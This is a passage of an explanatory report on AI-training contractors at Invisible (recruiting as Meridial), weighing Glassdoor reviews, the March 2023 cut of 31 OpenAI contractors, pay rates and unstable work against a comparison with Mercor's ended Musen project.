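In August 2024, a trainer complained in a Glassdoor review titled *Very low pay compared to competitors*, but also praised the pay as "reliable and consistent." Reuters' figures from the following month partly support the complaint. Invisible paid up to $40 an hour, while Outlier paid up to $50 and Labelbox paid from $15 for basic topics to $200 for subjects like quantum physics. But these are mostly maximums, and the reviewer didn't give a rate, a country or the names of the competitors.

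### What trainers say about the pay

Some other reviewers were happier with the pay. The trainer who complained of waiting for weeks without pay still called the rate "decent," and another, in Glassdoor's *Depends on when you join* (2024), called it "fairly good." But in May 2026, a Glassdoor reviewer found the pay "fairly low for what the project requires." A five-star review from the same month praised "good compensation and benefits," but it probably came from a salaried employee, since trainers get no benefits.

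Location may explain much of the disagreement. *Mixed Feelings* describes the pay as good "if you're not from the US or similar." A rate of $15 an hour buys much more in Argentina or India than in California.

Only one of these reviewers gave a figure. In Glassdoor's *Slave Wages & Invasive Tracking* (2024), a trainer reported earning $15 an hour in May 2024 and called it the minimum wage. That was about twice the US federal minimum of $7.25, but some states had minimums of around $15 or higher. Asplund's estimated pay range for raters also starts at $15.

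## How steady is the work, and what do trainers say about it?

Trainers have work only while a client has a project that needs them, and several have reported projects ending overnight. The best evidence of how this happens dates from March 2023, when Invisible cut 31 contractors from its work for OpenAI. The evidence since then is mostly anonymous reviews. Most reviewers who complain about unstable work also like choosing their hours.

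### The March 2023 cuts

By March 16, 2023, Invisible had let go of 31 contractors who were training OpenAI's language models. Business Insider reported the cuts that April, using screenshots of internal Slack messages, a recording of an all-staff meeting and a person familiar with the matter. The basic facts are fairly reliable because the messages and recording came from inside the company. Neither Invisible nor OpenAI responded to requests for comment. According to the Slack messages, hundreds of trainers worked with OpenAI. If "hundreds" means 200 to 900, Invisible cut about 3% to 16% of them.

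The cuts followed a rapid expansion. In *OpenAI has hired an army of contractors to make basic coding obsolete*, Albergotti and Matsakis (2023) reported that OpenAI had taken on roughly 1,000 remote contractors in six months, about 60% of them to label data and the rest to write code. They didn't say how many of these contractors came through Invisible.

At the March meeting, Kamron Palizban, Invisible's vice president of operations, told staff that OpenAI wanted fewer contractors because its business needs had changed. He said many of those who had lost their places worked on projects that did not give OpenAI a high enough return on its investment. Microsoft had invested $10 billion in OpenAI two months earlier, and OpenAI was still hiring its own staff.

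Grace Matelich, a partner and operations manager at Invisible, said the company had chosen whom to let go using performance metrics such as "quality" and "throughput," which presumably means how much work a trainer finishes in a given time. Some of the 31 had underperformed, and others had not yet qualified. Many had the option of moving to a different OpenAI team. Business Insider doesn't report how many did, so fewer than 31 people may have lost their work altogether.

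OpenAI's needs seem to have determined how many trainers Invisible kept, and the metrics helped determine which ones. A good trainer could still have been at risk if OpenAI no longer valued their project, especially if no other team had room. Matelich told the remaining trainers that they were still there because of the company's "faith and trust" in their ability, which was only part of the explanation.

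The financial risk fell largely on the trainers. When OpenAI decided that some work was no longer worth paying for, Invisible had fewer hours to sell and lost revenue. If the trainers had been employees, Invisible would have had to keep paying them until it dismissed them or found them other work. But it engaged them as contractors and paid them for the hours they worked, so it could stop paying them as soon as the tasks stopped.

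The setback was temporary for Invisible. Pedraza's figure of more than 1,000 contract workers on OpenAI's projects dates from 18 months later. It is not known whether any of the 31 were among them.

### Reports of lost work since 2024

Fourteen Glassdoor reviews from August 2024 to May 2026 discuss trainers' hours, projects or communication with the company. Eleven mention work ending suddenly, gaps in the work or too few hours.

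In 2024, trainers complained mainly that work ended suddenly. The trainer who waited weeks without pay that August also described "sporadic levels of work" and "projects cut without warning" on Glassdoor. In October, another Glassdoor reviewer wrote that there was no stability and that projects ended from one day to the next. A third reviewer said in December that contracts could end at any time "with no prior warning."

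A November Glassdoor review described a cycle of "overhiring and then massive layoffs after a few months." Overhiring would make some commercial sense for Invisible, because a large group of trainers can finish a client's order quickly and costs little to retain when there are no tasks. The trainers bear more of the cost, particularly if they have turned down other work.

The largest reported cut at Invisible, in spring 2025, rests on one anonymous Glassdoor review. In *We were dropped* (2025), posted on April 3, a trainer wrote that the company had ended a project with "less than a weeks notice and fired 450 employees." That is more than 14 times the number cut in March 2023. Web searches found nothing to corroborate the claim, and the trainer did not name the project or the client, or explain where the figure came from. The 450 were presumably contractors, not employees. A project of that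 size is plausible for a company that was advertising for more than 6,000 experts a month later, and the trainer doesn't seem especially bitter, having given Invisible three stars out of five and praised the "easy work." But the number is too poorly supported to use as a measure of Invisible's cuts.

Other reviewers in 2025 described a shortage of work rather than a single cut. In Glassdoor's *Good employer* (2025), a trainer who gave the company four stars wrote that projects were sometimes "scarce" or "on and off." Glassdoor's *No stability, no consistency, not a serious workplace* (2025), posted in June, is the most detailed complaint. It says that many people remained under contract with nothing to do, that clients could disappear for months, that nobody gave notice of task shortages, and that team leads still had work when ordinary trainers had none. A milder review from September, Glassdoor's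 *Remote AI Trainer* (2025), says, "Sometimes there was no work."

The reports continued in 2026. A trainer in Glassdoor's *Easy tasks but extremely low hours and poor feedback* (2026) had only two to four hours of work a week in May. At Meridial's American generalist rate of $20 an hour, that would pay $40 to $80 a week before tax. Two weeks later, in Glassdoor's *Flexible hours but inconsistent work availability* (2026), another trainer wrote that "the projects are on hold." The reviewer didn't say how many projects were on hold and probably didn't know the state of all of them. On May 27, a third reviewer said that projects ended "very abruptly, often without notice," and that this caused a lot of uncertainty and anxiety.

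A much angrier Glassdoor post from June 6, 2026 claims that most client accounts "have churned or are churning," meaning the clients have left or are leaving. If that were true, trainers could expect fewer projects. The writer mentions company offsites and an all-hands meeting, so they appear to be salaried staff and may have known more about clients than a trainer would. But the post isn't good evidence of a general fall in work, because it names no clients and much of it is an attack on the company's leadership.

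### Sharing out the tasks

Even when a project is running, it may not have enough tasks for everyone. The November 2024 reviewer on Glassdoor said that people working outside US Eastern hours sometimes found none left. Trainers can choose their hours, but when tasks run short they have to work when some are available, which for someone in India could mean working through the night.

The only account from a trainer who gave her full name is in the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*. Bisma Farooq, a freelance journalist in India, took up work for Invisible to help pay her bills. She anonymized images, labeled data and checked language in Urdu and English. She was paid by the task, whereas Invisible's recent ads offer hourly rates. She too described competition for assignments, which she found exhausting. She found the work uncreative and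 said her journalism usually paid better. She is still enrolled but has stopped doing the work. The article is undated and doesn't say when she started, so her experience may not reflect how Meridial assigns work now.

Trainers cannot always move to another project. The August 2024 reviewer on Glassdoor complained of an "inability to be transferred." Invisible did offer many of the people it cut in 2023 work on other teams, but those teams served the same client. A new client may want different languages or subjects, and some projects have their own tests.

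Part of the difficulty seems to have been finding out what other work existed. The June 2025 reviewer on Glassdoor said that trainers couldn't see projects unless the company had already brought them on board, and that its internal job marketplace had mostly old, low-paying postings. Meridial may have improved this. The company says on its testimonials page, *Wall of love*, that experts can "browse available opportunities." But they still need a match before they can start, so the "700+ engagements" on the same page doesn't mean that any one trainer can choose from 700 projects.

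### Communication and feedback

Several reviewers thought the company communicated badly. The June 2025 reviewer said that Slack was the only channel for updates and that the chief executive's monthly emails did not address the lack of work. The December 2024 reviewer on Glassdoor complained that clients and contractors barely communicated "until its too late for the contractors." This may be partly because Invisible stands between the trainers and the client. A trainer would normally hear about a change of plan only after the client had told Invisible and Invisible had decided what to do.

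Trainers also complained about feedback. If Invisible still uses quality scores to decide who stays, feedback can affect whether trainers keep their place. The October 2024 Glassdoor reviewer reported getting bad feedback "because education materials and support were missing." The trainer with two to four hours a week called the handling of feedback "awful," but had training material and found the tasks easy to follow. The two may have worked on different projects, or the training may have improved in between.

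Two reviewers alleged favoritism. One said in June 2025 that promotion to quality checker or team lead depended on it. The other wrote on Glassdoor on May 27, 2026 that hiring often depended on being "well-liked" rather than on merit or experience. Neither gave an example, and a disappointed candidate might see favoritism in a fair decision. The complaints about missing work are easier to believe, because trainers know whether they had tasks.

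### What trainers like

Eleven of the fourteen reviewers praised the freedom to choose when they worked. Three of those eleven gave Invisible only one star, including the June 2025 reviewer, who said a lack of work made the flexibility less useful. In Glassdoor's *Good job* (2024), a trainer gave the company five stars for flexible hours and work-life balance and had no complaints.

Three reviewers also said that Invisible paid on time, and none of the fourteen accused the company of failing to pay for hours they had worked. Invisible can pay every invoice on time and still have no work for a trainer the following week.

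Opinions of the work itself were more mixed. The October 2024 reviewer on Glassdoor found it interesting, depending on the project. Three others listed easy work or tasks as an advantage. The December 2024 reviewer on Glassdoor had met "some great people." But the reviewer of May 27, 2026 felt there was little culture, and that managers pushed for a "kumbaya type of cohesion" that was hard to achieve when projects ended suddenly and people kept leaving.

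Four of the eight testimonials on Meridial's *Wall of love* page are about fitting the work around the rest of life. Faraaz in Bangladesh, for example, trains models between studying for a graduate school entrance exam, making music and occasional counseling. Other trainers value the variety of the projects. Susan in Colombia uses her background in both science and fiction writing. None of the eight mentions pay or how often there is work.

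Meridial chose these testimonials, so they would be weak evidence on their own. But some of the company's harshest critics agree with them about flexibility, making it the best-supported benefit. The flexibility and the instability both come partly from Meridial setting no minimum hours. Trainers can take a week off without asking, but the company can also go a week without offering them work.

### How reliable the accounts are

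Eleven of the fourteen reviewers reported trouble getting steady work, but that proportion may not hold for all trainers. The reviewers chose to write, and they make up fewer than one in 200 of Invisible's 2024 workforce, even by the lower estimate of about 3,000. Someone who has just lost a project has more reason to post than someone who is busy with one. But people still hoping for work may avoid criticizing the company, even anonymously. There is no way to tell how far these effects cancel out.

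Glassdoor can also make complaints look more numerous than they are, because it shows the same few recent reviews beside many older ones and repeats them across its national sites. For example, the review of May 27, 2026 appears on most of the pages that show the other reviews.

Still, reviews written over almost two years describe much the same problem, and not all the reviewers have a grudge, since two of the four-star reviews mention irregular work. The reviews also fit what Business Insider documented in 2023, and Meridial itself warns that joining its network doesn't guarantee a project. Interruptions therefore seem to be a recurring part of the work, though it is unknown how many trainers they affect or how long they last.

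Web searches found no dated, first-hand Reddit thread about working for Invisible and no press report of a later cut at the company. The lack of press reports is only weak evidence that the work has been steady, because contractors may be bound by confidentiality agreements and a project can end without a public announcement.

### The promise of an expected length

The reports of sudden endings seem at odds with Meridial's promise to show a project's expected length, but they don't prove that the company has broken it. An expected length is an estimate, and eleven of the fourteen reviews are from before 2026, when Invisible was not yet recruiting through Meridial or was only starting to. The reviewer who complained of abrupt endings in May 2026 didn't say whether the projects had come with an estimate.

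The estimate also depends on the client. If a developer tells Invisible that it needs three months of work but cancels after three weeks, Invisible may have given the trainer an honest estimate that turned out to be wrong. Trainers would need to know how often projects last as long as predicted to rely on these estimates, and there appears to be no public figure for that.

### The Mercor comparison

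The same thing has happened on a much larger scale at Mercor, a rival supplier of contractors to AI developers. On November 11, 2025, Mercor told thousands of contractors that a project for Meta, code-named Musen, was ending because of "project scope changes." More than 5,000 people had worked on it at its peak, according to two contractors quoted in Business Insider's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers*. Several contractors said they had recently heard that it would run until the end of the year.

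Some of the Musen contractors who reviewed videos from Instagram and Facebook had reported recent pauses and cuts to their promised hours, according to *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts* (Ngo, 2025). According to a transcript of a Forbes video on Dailymotion, Mercor also shut down the project's Slack group, and contractors went to Reddit to work out what had happened before an explanatory email arrived.

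Mercor then offered contractors a place on a similar project, Nova, at $16 an hour instead of $21. It said Nova would have steadier work and allow more hours a week. A contractor would need to work about 31% more hours to earn the same amount. One person who made the switch told Business Insider that the tasks were the same as on Musen.

Mercor called the information "inaccurate" but declined to say which details it disputed. Its spokesperson also said the company had always been open about the work being temporary and project-based. Invisible could say much the same about Meridial. At both companies, telling people in general terms that work is temporary did not prepare them for a particular project ending when it did.

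Workers at other suppliers also report running out of tasks. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid for time when no tasks were available. People with complaints may have been more likely to respond, and the survey measured waits within a working week, not the gaps of weeks or months that some of Invisible's trainers describe.

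Breaking Even This Week's more recent newsletter, *Breaking Even April 15* (2026), analyzed 866 Reddit posts about Invisible's rivals. Empty task queues came up in 17.3% of the posts about TELUS's annotation platform and 15.7% of those about Labelbox's Alignerr. These percentages count posts, not workers, and the newsletter earns commission on some of its links to the platforms.

Work is therefore unstable at other companies too, but the evidence is too uneven to say whether Invisible is better or worse. None of the fourteen reviewers reported that Invisible had offered them similar work at lower pay, as Mercor did.
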